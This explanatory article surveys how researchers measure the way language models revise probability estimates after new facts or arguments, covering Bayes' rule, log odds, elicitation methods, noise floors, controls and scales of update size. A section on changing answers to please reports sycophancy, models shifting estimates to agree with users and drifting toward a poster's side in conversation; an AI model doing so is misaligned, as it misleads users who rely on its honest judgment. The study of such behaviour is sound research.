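# Measuring how much language models revise their estimates after new considerations

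## What it means for a language model to change an estimate

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. It can estimate how likely something is, and people increasingly use it to help them make judgments. If someone then gives the model a new fact or argument and asks the same question again, the second estimate may differ from the first. Researchers measure that difference to learn how the model weighs new information.

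In one trial, a researcher tells a model that the ground is wet and that passers-by are holding umbrellas, then asks for the probability that it has rained. The model answers 80 percent. The researcher adds one sentence saying that a water-splashing festival is taking place nearby and asks again, and the model answers 50 percent. The scene comes from *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026); the percentages are illustrative.

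The 80 percent is the first estimate (the prior, in probability theory) and the 50 percent is the later estimate (the posterior). The update is the later estimate minus the first, here minus 30 percentage points. A consideration is any argument, fact or report that the model reads after its first answer and that might bear on the question, such as the sentence about the festival.

### Bayes' rule and log odds

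Whether a drop of 30 points is the right size is a matter for Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how an observation should change a probability. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 80 percent is 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

later odds = first odds × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ probability of the observation if the claim is false)

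The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that if it has rained, the chance of a festival nearby is 5 percent, because the festival would be a coincidence. If it has not rained, something else must explain the wet ground and the umbrellas, and a festival would explain both, so suppose its chance is 20 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 5 ÷ 20, or one quarter. Multiplying the earlier odds of 4 to 1 by one quarter gives 1 to 1, a probability of 50 percent, so the model's update was exactly right. If the second chance had been 40 percent, the ratio would have been one eighth and the correct later estimate 33 percent. Somebody has to supply these likelihoods, and outside of games with coins and dice, people can disagree about them.

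Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. The log odds of a probability p are log(p ÷ (1 − p)). A common unit is the deciban (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. Odds of 4 to 1 are about +6 dB, the festival adds −6 dB, and the sum is 0 dB, or even odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, gives an example that starts at 50 percent and adds five independent observations, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability rises to 67, 80, 89, 94 and 97 percent. The steps shrink from 17 percentage points to 3, although every observation is equally strong. In log odds, each step is 3 dB.

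When a probability is near 0 or 1, a small change in it can be a large change in log odds. Arbital gives the example of an HIV screening test in a population where about 1 person in 100,000 has the virus. A positive result is about 500 times as likely in an infected person as in an uninfected one, so it raises the odds of infection to about 1 in 200. The probability rises by only half a percentage point, but the log odds rise by 27 dB. Saying that an estimate "barely moved" is therefore ambiguous unless the scale is given.

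### New evidence and new arguments

The festival is new evidence because it is a fact about that street on that day that the model had no access to. The researcher could instead have written that street-cleaning lorries also leave the ground wet, and that some people carry umbrellas against the sun. That would be an argument the model could have generated without being told, since it contains no information about that particular street.

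An ideal reasoner would treat new facts very differently from an argument that contains none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the standard procedure, conditionalization. The reasoner assigns zero probability to every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1. An argument without new facts rules out nothing, so the estimate stays the same. The ideal reasoner had already weighed the lorries and the parasols before giving the first estimate. The estimate might still move slightly, because someone's choice to raise this argument rather than another is itself weak evidence.

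This ideal requires certainty about every logical truth, however complicated. It also seems to rule out some good reasoning. In 1915 Einstein worked out that his new theory of gravity entailed an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, though he had collected no new data. Some philosophers reply that he learned the logical fact that the theory entails the old observation. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this reply lets the reasoner be unsure of a logical fact, which the usual rules of probability seem to forbid.

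Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, requires certainty about all of logic only from agents with no limits on computation or memory. His example is a first-year logic student who has not yet checked a formula that is true in every case. The student is not irrational to start out unsure and to grow more certain as each of the four rows of the truth table comes out true. On Pettigrew's account, a reasoner need only respect the possibilities that its own experience and thinking have not yet excluded. Reasoning excludes possibilities just as observation does, so a limited reasoner may rightly revise its estimates in response to either.

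Pettigrew still holds that a reasoner ought to think whenever the expected improvement in its later decisions is worth more than the time and effort thinking takes.

A language model that answers with limited computation is a limited reasoner in this sense. If it lowers its estimate by 20 points after reading about street-cleaning lorries, the change may be correct, but it shows that the first estimate left out something a little more thought would have supplied. In practice, evidence and argument are often hard to separate, because a "new" fact may have been in the model's training data and most real arguments include some facts.

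### Changing an answer to please

Suppose the user writes "I don't think it rained" without giving a reason, and the model lowers its estimate from 80 percent to 55. This may be sycophancy, which means changing an answer to agree with the user rather than because of the reasons given. But a person's opinion is sometimes evidence. A user who was in the street all morning knows more than the model about whether it rained, so the model should revise its estimate. The revision is sycophantic only to the extent that it exceeds what the user's plausible knowledge could justify.

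It can therefore be legitimate for a model's estimate to depend on who vouches for a statement. Jhang presented the same sentences in two wordings, "Here is something else you learned" and "Someone said that," to 15 configurations of models and access methods. The hearsay wording reduced the average movement in 13 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. Some discount for hearsay is sensible, but in several configurations the hearsay wording also made estimates move the wrong way more often, which a simple discount would not explain.

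A model's judgments can also shift gradually toward the user's side when nobody is pressing it to change its mind. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models had to predict the community's verdict as the story unfolded. Their judgments favored the poster more when they were in conversation with a simulated poster than when they read the same evidence as onlookers. This resembles sycophancy but is not a pure case of it, because the poster told a story rather than disputing an answer.

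### Direction and size

A model can revise an estimate in the right direction but by much too little or much too much. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at the start. After h heads in n tosses, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so three heads in four tosses should move an estimate from 50 percent to 67 percent. A model that answers 52 percent and another that answers 95 percent both move in the right direction, but neither forecasts well.

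Samanta and colleagues found errors of both kinds when they showed seven open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, sequences of a hundred flips. The estimates usually moved in the direction the flips supported, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, while those of larger models often moved close to 0 or 1 when the correct answer was still moderate. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used real biological experiments as the evidence and measured each update in decibans. Here too, the models on average raised their estimates after supporting results and lowered them after contrary ones, but by more than the eventual outcomes justified.

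The size of a revision is harder to grade than its direction because judging size requires a reference amount. Jhang found average movements of 16 to 29 points in the expected direction but declined to call them too large or too small, because the human annotators had marked only the direction in which each sentence should move the estimate.

### Earlier work on people and on models

Psychologists have asked the same question about people. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found in three experiments that people usually revised their estimates by less than Bayes' theorem prescribes. This effect, which they called conservatism, did not depend on the starting probability and stayed constant as data accumulated.

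*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), a technical report from the same laboratory, describes how such an experiment worked. The experimenter chose one of ten bags of poker chips. Some bags held mostly red chips and the others mostly blue, and the participants knew how many bags there were of each type and the proportions of the chips, for instance 70 to 30. The experimenter then drew twenty chips one at a time, returning each to the bag, and after every draw the participants restated the probability that the chosen bag was of each type.

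With 70–30 bags, each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same factor. If the odds start even, drawing nine more red chips than blue raises them to (7/3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1, which is a probability above 0.999. People gave probabilities of 0.80 to 0.90 when the answer under Bayes' rule was that high. In a related experiment, students who answered in probabilities responded as if the 70–30 bags were 55–45. However, Edwards also reported that people changed their estimates too much when each observation provided almost no information.

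*The importance of being conservative* defends conservatism with a proof that a reasoner who wrongly treats related observations as independent, or takes unreliable data at face value, will usually end up with odds that are too extreme. Related observations and unreliable data are very common outside the laboratory, so a cautious update may be the better policy there, even though it looks like an error in a task with independent draws and reliable data.

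In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) adapted a classic experiment on human reasoning into Belief-R, a dataset that was an early test of revision itself in language models. A model first reads two premises, that a student works late in the library whenever she has an essay to finish and that she has one now. It should conclude that she will study late. The model then reads one of two versions of a third premise. One version, "If the library stays open then she will study late in the library," suggests a further requirement, so the model should now answer that she may or may not study late. The other version mentions textbooks to read, which is just another reason to go, so the model should keep its original conclusion.

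Wilie and colleagues tested about thirty models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, and scored each by averaging its accuracy on the two kinds of item. The best model scored about 50 percent. A model that never withdrew a conclusion would score the same, because it would get every "stand" item right and every "withdraw" item wrong. Models that were better at withdrawing conclusions also tended to withdraw them when they should not have. The models are now old, and the answer key is debatable, because in strict logic the sentence about the library leaves the first conclusion intact. The expected answer reflects what most human readers infer.

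The answer format is the more important limit for measuring revision. "She may or may not" covers a probability of 5 percent as well as one of 95, so Belief-R can record that a model withdrew a conclusion but not how far any probability moved. *DeltaLogic* (2026), a later test that makes small edits to the premises of logic problems, distinguishes more kinds of failure. Some small models wrongly kept their old answers, and others wrongly switched to uncertain ones.

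### Firm answers and closed ones

A small change after a new consideration may mean that the model had already taken the point into account, or that nothing would have changed its estimate much.

An estimate alone does not show how far new evidence would move it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, point out that one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a 50 percent chance of heads next, but one more head should move the first estimate to 60 percent and the second only to about 51. A model whose user has told it to treat the probability as exactly 50 percent whatever happens would still answer 50 percent after that head, almost the same as a reasoner who has seen forty tosses. One head is too little evidence to distinguish the two, but sixty heads in a row would be enough, since the reasoner should then be at 79 percent and the instructed model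 would still be at 50. Later tests therefore pair strong considerations with weak ones.

How firmly a language model holds an estimate also depends on how the evidence was presented. Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models the results of 64 tosses, then measured how many new tosses the old ones counted for. An ideal reasoner would give the old tosses the same weight as 64 new ones. Depending on the model, they counted for 20 to 53 new tosses when the models read the full sequence, and for 9 to 151 when the models read only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

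## Reading a model's estimate before and after, and the noise in the reading

Measuring an update requires two estimates from the model, and there are four common ways to get an estimate. A researcher can ask the model to state a probability, read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask for several candidate values with weights. Each method distorts the estimate in ways that can hide a real update or create a false one.

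### Stated numbers

The simplest method is to ask the model "What is the probability that it has rained?" and record the number in the reply. But models use very few different numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions, and state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of its replies.

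The confidence levels the models favored were also too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68 percent of the questions and was right on only 79 percent of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95 and was right on 85 percent of those questions. The models in this study were rating answers they had just chosen, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests one reason such ratings run high. Asking for the probability of an event, without having the model choose an answer first, at least avoids that problem.

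People use round numbers too. As *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out, a speaker who gives a 65 percent chance of rain often means "about 65." That does little harm in conversation, but it matters when we measure the difference between two estimates. If a model rounds to the nearest 10, a change from 66 to 74 percent disappears, while a change from 74 to 76 looks like 10 points.

Answers near 0 or 100 percent leave little room for revision in one direction. A model that starts at 100 percent cannot go higher, so a supporting fact will seem to have had no effect. In seven of the configurations that Jhang tested for *Hearsay or Fact?*, between 14 and 42 percent of the directly stated probabilities were at most 5 or at least 95.

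Despite all this, a stated probability can be a good summary of how a strong model will behave. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases drawn from kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. They then inferred the single hidden degree of belief that best accounted for the model's answers in each case. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers. In weak models it had much less, so a change in a weak model's stated probability may be a poor guide to what the model would now do.

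### Token probabilities

A language model computes a score for every possible token (a word or piece of a word) before producing the next one. Researchers can convert the scores for "yes" and "no" into probabilities to get an estimate that isn't limited to round numbers. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) supports this method by arguing that a researcher who sees only sampled answers cannot easily tell a change in the model's beliefs from random variation in sampling.

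Raw token probabilities can be far too extreme. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers to work out that Gemma 3 12B's scores should be divided by 3.3. If the score for "yes" is 6.6 higher than the score for "no," this correction lowers the probability of "yes" from 99.9 percent to 88 percent. It also divides every measured change in log odds by 3.3.

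The method also has practical limits. Some companies do not release the scores for their commercial models. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that an outcome such as a three-letter airport code may take several tokens, so the probability of the first token is not the probability of the outcome. If the model writes text before its answer, the scores depend on that text. When Jhang asked GPT-4.1 mini for several weighted estimates, it seemed in 76 percent of cases to draft the numbers first and then copy them into the required format. While copying, the model gave the next digit a probability close to 1, however uncertain its rain forecast had been.

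Stated and token-based estimates sometimes differ. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that a model's stated choice probabilities differed from those implied by its token probabilities. The token probabilities also varied from run to run, even when the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, was 0. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 30 difficult science questions and found that a coefficient describing how its probabilities were transformed was about 1.06 with stated numbers and 0.80 with token probabilities. If a trial used one method before the consideration and the other after it, the measured update would include the difference between methods.

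### Repeated sampling

A researcher can also ask the model a yes-or-no question 100 times and treat 70 "yes" answers as an estimate of 70 percent. The standard error of a proportion p from n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.6 percentage points here. Reducing it to 1 point would take 2,100 calls.

The more serious objection is that how often a model gives an answer doesn't measure how strongly it believes that answer. Someone who thinks rain is 70 percent likely and must pick the likelier outcome will answer "rain" every time. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, 300 requests to Llama 3.3 70B for a single travel destination produced only two different places, while one request for a full list with probabilities produced 35.

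Sampling works better when combined with stated numbers, with the researcher asking for a probability 20 times and averaging the answers. This reduces random variation but not overconfidence. The model has to start from scratch for each answer, with new reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several different pieces of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probabilities after each piece. About half of the variance among the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so 20 answers that all follow the same reasoning would miss that half.

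### Several weighted values

The fourth method is to ask for several estimates in one reply, each with a weight. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to estimate the probability that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. The model gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925 percent, and the model's answer to the direct question was 2 percent. The five values are not independent samples, because the model wrote each one with the earlier ones in its context.

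This format reduces the crowding near 0 and 100. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, the share of extreme answers from the small model OLMo-2 fell from 42 percent to 5 percent. But the same model's average movement in the expected direction also fell, from 20.0 points to 6.3. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, average movement fell only from 25.3 points to 22.8. The measured movement also depends on how the researcher combines the values. With Gemma 4 31B, the weighted average gave 2.9 points less movement than the direct question, and a plain average of the same five values gave 7.0 points less.

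Less movement could be an improvement if the models had been overreacting, so the follow-up study included problems with known answers. Asking for weights, rather than five values without weights, raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Averaging the same replies with or without their weights changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. Nearly all the added error in those tests therefore came from asking for weights rather than from using them in the average.

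### One conversation or two

If a researcher adds the festival sentence in the same conversation, the model can read its first answer before giving the second. The alternative is separate sessions, one with the street scene alone and one with the scene and the festival. Jhang used separate sessions and describes the result as a difference between the probabilities reported for two inputs, which is not the same as a revision within one process of reasoning. Separate sessions measure how much the sentence affects the model's answer, while a single conversation measures what a user would see, including any tendency to stand by an earlier answer or give way under questioning.

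Kumaran and colleagues measured how showing a model its first answer affects its second. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 percent, and chose again. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer in 13.1 percent of trials when the first answer was visible and in 32.5 percent when it was hidden. Showing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

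The clearest comparison comes from trials in which the advice was blank, so the model learned nothing new. When its first answer was hidden, the model sometimes switched, and its confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly. When the answer was visible, it never switched and became overconfident. Copying alone doesn't explain this, because in an easier task, picking the even one of two numbers, the model changed a planted wrong first answer 74.5 percent of the time.

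The wording of the second request also matters. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked models mathematical questions and then repeatedly told them to "Think again." The accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 40.7 percent to a low of 30.1 percent. When the researchers repeated the question instead, accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. The models are old, and accuracy can hide changes because newly wrong answers offset newly right ones. Still, "Think again" is evidently not a neutral way to ask for a second estimate, perhaps because it suggests that the first was mistaken.

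Separate sessions avoid these influences, but they are noisier because the model samples each answer independently. Within one conversation, the model can repeat its earlier number, so asking again without adding anything new may make an estimate look perfectly stable even though it would have been different in another session.

### *Hearsay or Fact?* in detail

Jhang's study shows what separate sessions can and cannot establish. It uses a dataset in which each premise is a photo caption, each hypothesis is a further claim about the scene, and people wrote sentences to strengthen or weaken the hypothesis. Jhang selected 240 premise-hypothesis pairs, each with one strengthening and one weakening sentence. Two small models running on local hardware answered all 240, and the other 13 configurations answered 120 of them.

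Each prompt described the scene, added one sentence or none, and asked how likely the hypothesis was "using common sense." The main measure is signed movement, which counts an update as positive when it goes in the direction that the annotators marked. Averaged over the two sentences of a pair, it is:

signed movement = ½ × [(estimate after strengthening − first estimate) + (first estimate − estimate after weakening)]

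If the first estimate is 60 percent and the later ones are 80 and 30, the signed movement is (20 + 30) ÷ 2 = 25 points. The first estimate cancels out, leaving half the gap between 80 and 30. An error in the first estimate therefore cannot affect the study's main result, which compares only the two later estimates.

| Configuration | Signed movement (points) | Reduction when "someone said" it (points) |
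|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 28.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 |
| OLMo-2 7B, local | 20.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.4 | 7.1 |
| GLM-4 9B | 19.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, online | 18.7 | 3.8 |
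| Qwen3.5 4B | 18.7 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, local | 18.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Xing4.0 29B | 16.1 | 2.6 |

The hearsay wording reliably reduced the movement in every configuration except gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 4B.

The effects of individual sentences varied considerably around the averages. In the two local models, 16 to 29 percent of the sentences did not change the stated probability, possibly because both estimates fell on the same round number. Across all 15 configurations, 5 to 25 percent of the sentences moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Many of these reversals were 10 points or less and could be chance differences between sessions. Others may be due to doubtful labels, since people who checked the original dataset judged about 9 percent of the sentences labeled as weakening to be strengthening.

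Some of the reversals after hearsay look like reasonable inferences. One scene showed two college football players in a game, and the weakening sentence was that the players were all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its estimate from 80 percent to 0 when the prompt presented this as fact, but raised it to 100 when the prompt presented it as something "someone said." Jhang thinks the model dismissed the claim as incompatible with college football.

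The annotations give only directions, so they can't be used to determine whether a movement of 25 points is too small or too large for a given sentence. Jhang proposes settling this by asking people for probabilities before and after they read the same sentences. Even with that reference, whether a model appears to move too much or too little could depend on the format of the question, because the weighted format cut OLMo-2's movement by more than two-thirds on the same sentences.

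### The noise floor

Jhang also gave the three original models the same prompts a second time for 20 of the pairs, with nothing changed between the two sessions. The two stated probabilities differed by an average of 9.6 points for the local Qwen3 8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2 and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. This average difference is the noise floor, and a researcher who ignores it will mistake random variation for a response to new considerations.

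Its size follows from the spread of the answers. Suppose that the two answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Their difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. The absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. Multiplying the two gives:

expected absolute difference = σ√2 × √(2/π) = 2σ ÷ √π

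If each answer has a standard deviation of 5 points, two answers will differ on average by 10 ÷ 1.77, or about 5.6 points, even with no new information. Jhang's repeats imply standard deviations of roughly 8.5 points for Qwen3 8B, 6.8 for OLMo-2 and 2.0 for GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures are approximate because answers that cluster on round numbers do not follow a normal distribution.

Subtracting the noise floor from the measured difference understates the real change, because noise inflates large changes much less than small ones. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points, which gives a noise floor of 5.6, and a consideration shifts the average answer by 5 points. The expected absolute difference is then about 7.0 points, and subtracting the noise floor leaves only 1.4. For a real shift of 20 points, the expected difference is almost exactly 20, and subtraction would reduce it to about 14.4.

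One remedy is to keep the sign of each change when averaging. Random differences are as often positive as negative, so they cancel over many questions. This is why Jhang could get a fairly precise average from Qwen3 8B, with a 95 percent interval of 16.5 to 20.7 points, even though single answers from that model are unreliable. But signed averages require knowing whether each consideration should raise or lower the estimate, and people may not agree on that for an argument about consciousness or ethics.

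The other remedy is to average several answers from before the new consideration and several from after, then take the difference. With n answers in each average, the noise floor shrinks by a factor of √n, so twenty would reduce it from 5.6 points to about 1.3.

### An unbiased estimate of the squared change

Averaging leaves some noise behind, but a researcher who measures the squared change can correct for it exactly. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies whether consistency can test philosophical competence, describes the method in a blog post. Let X be the model's answers before the consideration and Y its answers after it, with n independent samples of each. The method estimates the squared difference between their true averages.

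The obvious approach is to square the difference between the two sample means. This overestimates on average. The difference between the sample means has a variance of (variance of X + variance of Y) ÷ n, and the expected square of any random quantity is the square of its average plus its variance. The excess is therefore exactly that variance, and the correction is to subtract it:

estimated squared change = (mean of X − mean of Y)² − (variance of X + variance of Y) ÷ n

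The true variances are unknown, so the researcher uses the sample variances, which require at least two answers before the consideration and two after. Suppose 20 answers before the consideration average 60 percent, 20 answers after it average 64 percent, and both sets have a standard deviation of 5 points. The estimated squared change is 16 − (25 + 25) ÷ 20 = 13.5, so the estimated change is about 3.7 points.

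With only two answers on each side and the same averages, the estimate would be 16 − 25 = −9. A squared change cannot be negative, but an unbiased estimate of one can, because it must sometimes fall below the true value to balance the times it lands above. The researcher has to keep the negative values when averaging over many questions, because replacing them with zeros would bring the overestimate back. Oesterheld uses squares because there is probably no comparable unbiased estimator for the absolute difference.

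In Oesterheld's own experiment, the two sets of answers were a model's ratings of a critique and of a reworded version, with 20 to 40 samples for each wording. A model that gave every critique nearly the same rating would have looked consistent, so Oesterheld divided the result by the variance of the model's ratings over the whole dataset. The post acknowledges that a model can improve its score by giving many ratings of 0 and 1, which raises the variance without making consistency harder.

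### Controls

The correction removes random variation between answers to the same prompt, but it cannot show whether a change came from the content of the consideration or from something else about the second prompt. A sound trial needs three comparisons to determine that.

The first is a repeat with no new content, set up the same way as the main trial. If the main trial takes place in one conversation, the repeat should too. Kumaran and colleagues did this with a condition that hid the answer and left the advice blank. Any change in the answer there had to come from sampling or from the model's sensitivity to small differences in the prompt.

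The second control is an irrelevant sentence. Any added sentence lengthens the prompt and may suggest that the researcher expects a different answer, so the control sentence should resemble the real consideration as closely as possible. In the follow-up study, Jhang did this for questions about quantities, presenting the same misleading number once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as the figure from a reliable reference source. If a model's estimate moves equally far in both cases, the model is responding to the number regardless of its source.

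The third is a paraphrase, which tests whether wording alone moves the estimate. The researcher should reword the question without adding a consideration, and should also try the consideration itself in more than one wording. The paraphrase must come without pressure to reconsider. In experiments by He and colleagues, accuracy fell on reworded questions, by an average of 15.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku on mathematical problems. But each reworded question followed "Think again," "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong," so the drop could be due to the new wording, the challenge or both.

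## Absolute and relative size of a change

When a model raises an estimate from 40 to 50 percent, the change is 10 percentage points, or 25 percent of the first estimate. A researcher who ranks several changes by size can get opposite orders from the two figures.

The absolute update size is the distance between the two estimates in the units of the answer, here 10 points. The update itself is the same difference with its sign kept, and Yuan, Ding and Vlachos study it in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2026). The relative update size is the distance divided by another quantity. Researchers choose different divisors, so "relative change" is ambiguous unless they name the one they use. Kumaran and colleagues use both "absolute" and "relative", and they express a "relative" reduction in confidence as a percentage of the first estimate. Others divide by the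 most the estimate could have moved in that direction, by the change that Bayes' rule calls for, or by the change under another prompt.

### Three changes on five scales

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, divide each change by the room the first estimate had to move in that direction, which they call headroom. A first estimate of 40 percent can rise by at most 60 points and fall by at most 40, so they divide a rise by 60 and a fall by 40. Yuan and colleagues divide the change by the mean of the two estimates and call the result a symmetric percentage change. Igoe and colleagues use the change in log odds, measured in decibans.

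| Scale | 40 to 50 percent | 2 to 5 percent | 90 to 96 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Share of the first estimate | 25% | 150% | 7% |
| Share of the mean of the two estimates | 22% | 86% | 6% |
| Share of the room left to move | 17% | 3% | 60% |
| Change in log odds | 1.8 dB | 4.1 dB | 4.3 dB |

The move from 40 to 50 percent is the largest of the three in percentage points but the smallest in log odds, because it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The move from 2 to 5 percent multiplies them by 2.6, and the move from 90 to 96 percent multiplies them by 2.7, from 9 to 1 up to 24 to 1. The move from 2 to 5 percent is the largest as a share of the first estimate and the smallest as a share of the distance from the first estimate to 100 percent.

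Each scale is useful for a different practical question. A ticket that pays $1,000 if the event happens gains $100 in expected value from the first change and $30 from the second, so points are the right measure for its holder. An insurer covering the event would have to raise a fair premium by 150 percent after the second change. If the third estimate is the chance that a machine works, the expected number of failures has dropped by 60 percent. Log odds are the natural scale for how much weight a model gave to a piece of evidence, because equally strong evidence always counts the same on that scale.

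Suppose a second model, known to be right 80 percent of the time, contradicts the first model's answer to a two-way question. This disagreement divides the odds on the first answer by 4. A confidence of 50 percent should fall to 20, 67 to 33, 90 to 69, and 99 to 96. The correct changes are 30, 33, 21 and 3 points, or 60, 50, 23 and 3 percent of the first estimate, but each is a 6 dB change in log odds. A model that lost 20 points each time would look consistent when measured in points, but it would revise too little at 50 percent and far too much at 99. Kumaran and colleagues found that the absolute changes of Gemma 3 12B did not follow the curve expected of an ideal reasoner.

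### Negations and reversals

A model that raises the probability of an event from 2 to 5 percent also lowers the probability that it won't happen from 98 to 95 percent. Dividing this same change by the first estimate gives 150 percent for one wording and 3 percent for the other, so a researcher could make a model look volatile or steady just by rewording the question. Dividing by the mean of the two estimates has the same problem, giving 86 percent and 3 percent.

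The change in log odds is the same size under both wordings, +4.1 dB for the event and −4.1 dB for its negation. The change in percentage points is also the same size under both. So is the change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction, because that maximum is 98 points for both the event's rise and its negation's fall.

The share of the room also gives different sizes for a change and its reversal. Suppose the model moves from 2 to 5 percent after reading a report, then learns that the report was false and returns to 2. The increase uses 3 percent of the room above the starting estimate, while the decrease uses 60 percent of the room below 5. Only points, log odds and the symmetric percentage change give the same size in both directions. Of those three, only points and log odds also give the same size when the claim is replaced by its negation.

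The choice of scale can reverse a study's result. Zeng and Zhang gave Qwen3-8B the records of intensive-care patients and asked for the probability that each would go onto a ventilator within 24 hours. They then varied the newest breathing measurements while keeping the model's previous assessment fixed. Slightly worse measurements raised the estimate by an average of 16.4 points, and measurements that were better by the same amount lowered it by 11.7. The estimate therefore moved more in points when the measurements got worse, but as a share of the room it had to move in that direction, it moved slightly more when they got better, by 0.03. When the measurements changed strongly, the estimate moved more for worse measurements on both scales.

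This can happen with a single patient. From a first estimate of 30 percent, a rise of 16 points is 23 percent of the largest possible rise, and a fall of 12 points is 40 percent of the largest possible fall. In log odds the changes are 3.0 and 2.9 dB, so by that measure the model responded almost equally to the good and bad news. Zeng and Zhang had a sound reason to divide by the largest possible change, since an estimate of 30 percent cannot fall by 40 points, but log odds also account for the limits at 0 and 100.

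### Dividing by a reference update

Judging whether a change was too large requires a reference update, the change that some standard prescribes. Kumaran and colleagues divided the model's change in confidence on each trial by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, the ratio was 2.58 for advice that contradicted that answer and 1.10 for advice that agreed with it. At a ratio of 2.58, confidence would drop by about 26 points where Bayes' rule prescribes a drop of 10.

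The ratio of a model's update to the correct update becomes unstable when the correct update is small. If the correct update is half a point and the model moves 3 points, the ratio is 6, though the error may be only noise. When advice on a two-way question is right half the time, it carries no information, so the correct update is zero and the ratio is undefined.

Fitting a line through many updates avoids dividing by any single small number. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) plotted each change in a model's log odds against the change implied by the model's own likelihoods. The slope ran from 0.30 to 0.48 for the ten models whose slopes they tabulate, so these models moved less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied.

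They also report a correlation of 0.48 to 0.74 between the two quantities. Correlation doesn't measure the size of updates, because it stays the same if every update doubles. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* found that, in a card game, the updates of Llama 3.1 70B were three to six times too large and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct ones. Shrinking them would fix their average size but leave them almost unrelated to the evidence.

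Igoe and colleagues use real outcomes as the reference. If a model's updates are the right size, the hypotheses it raised by 6 dB should have odds of being true that are 6 dB higher than those of hypotheses that started at the same estimate and barely changed. They sort the updates into five groups by size, calculate how much the odds of being true actually changed in each group, and fit a slope, β. A model without reasoning or extra training had a β of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. After training on the task, β was 0.89.

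For Kumaran and colleagues and for Imran and colleagues, a value below 1 means that the model updated too little, but for Igoe and colleagues it means that the model updated too much, because β is the factor by which one would have to multiply the updates to correct them. Anyone comparing the papers has to check which quantity is the numerator.

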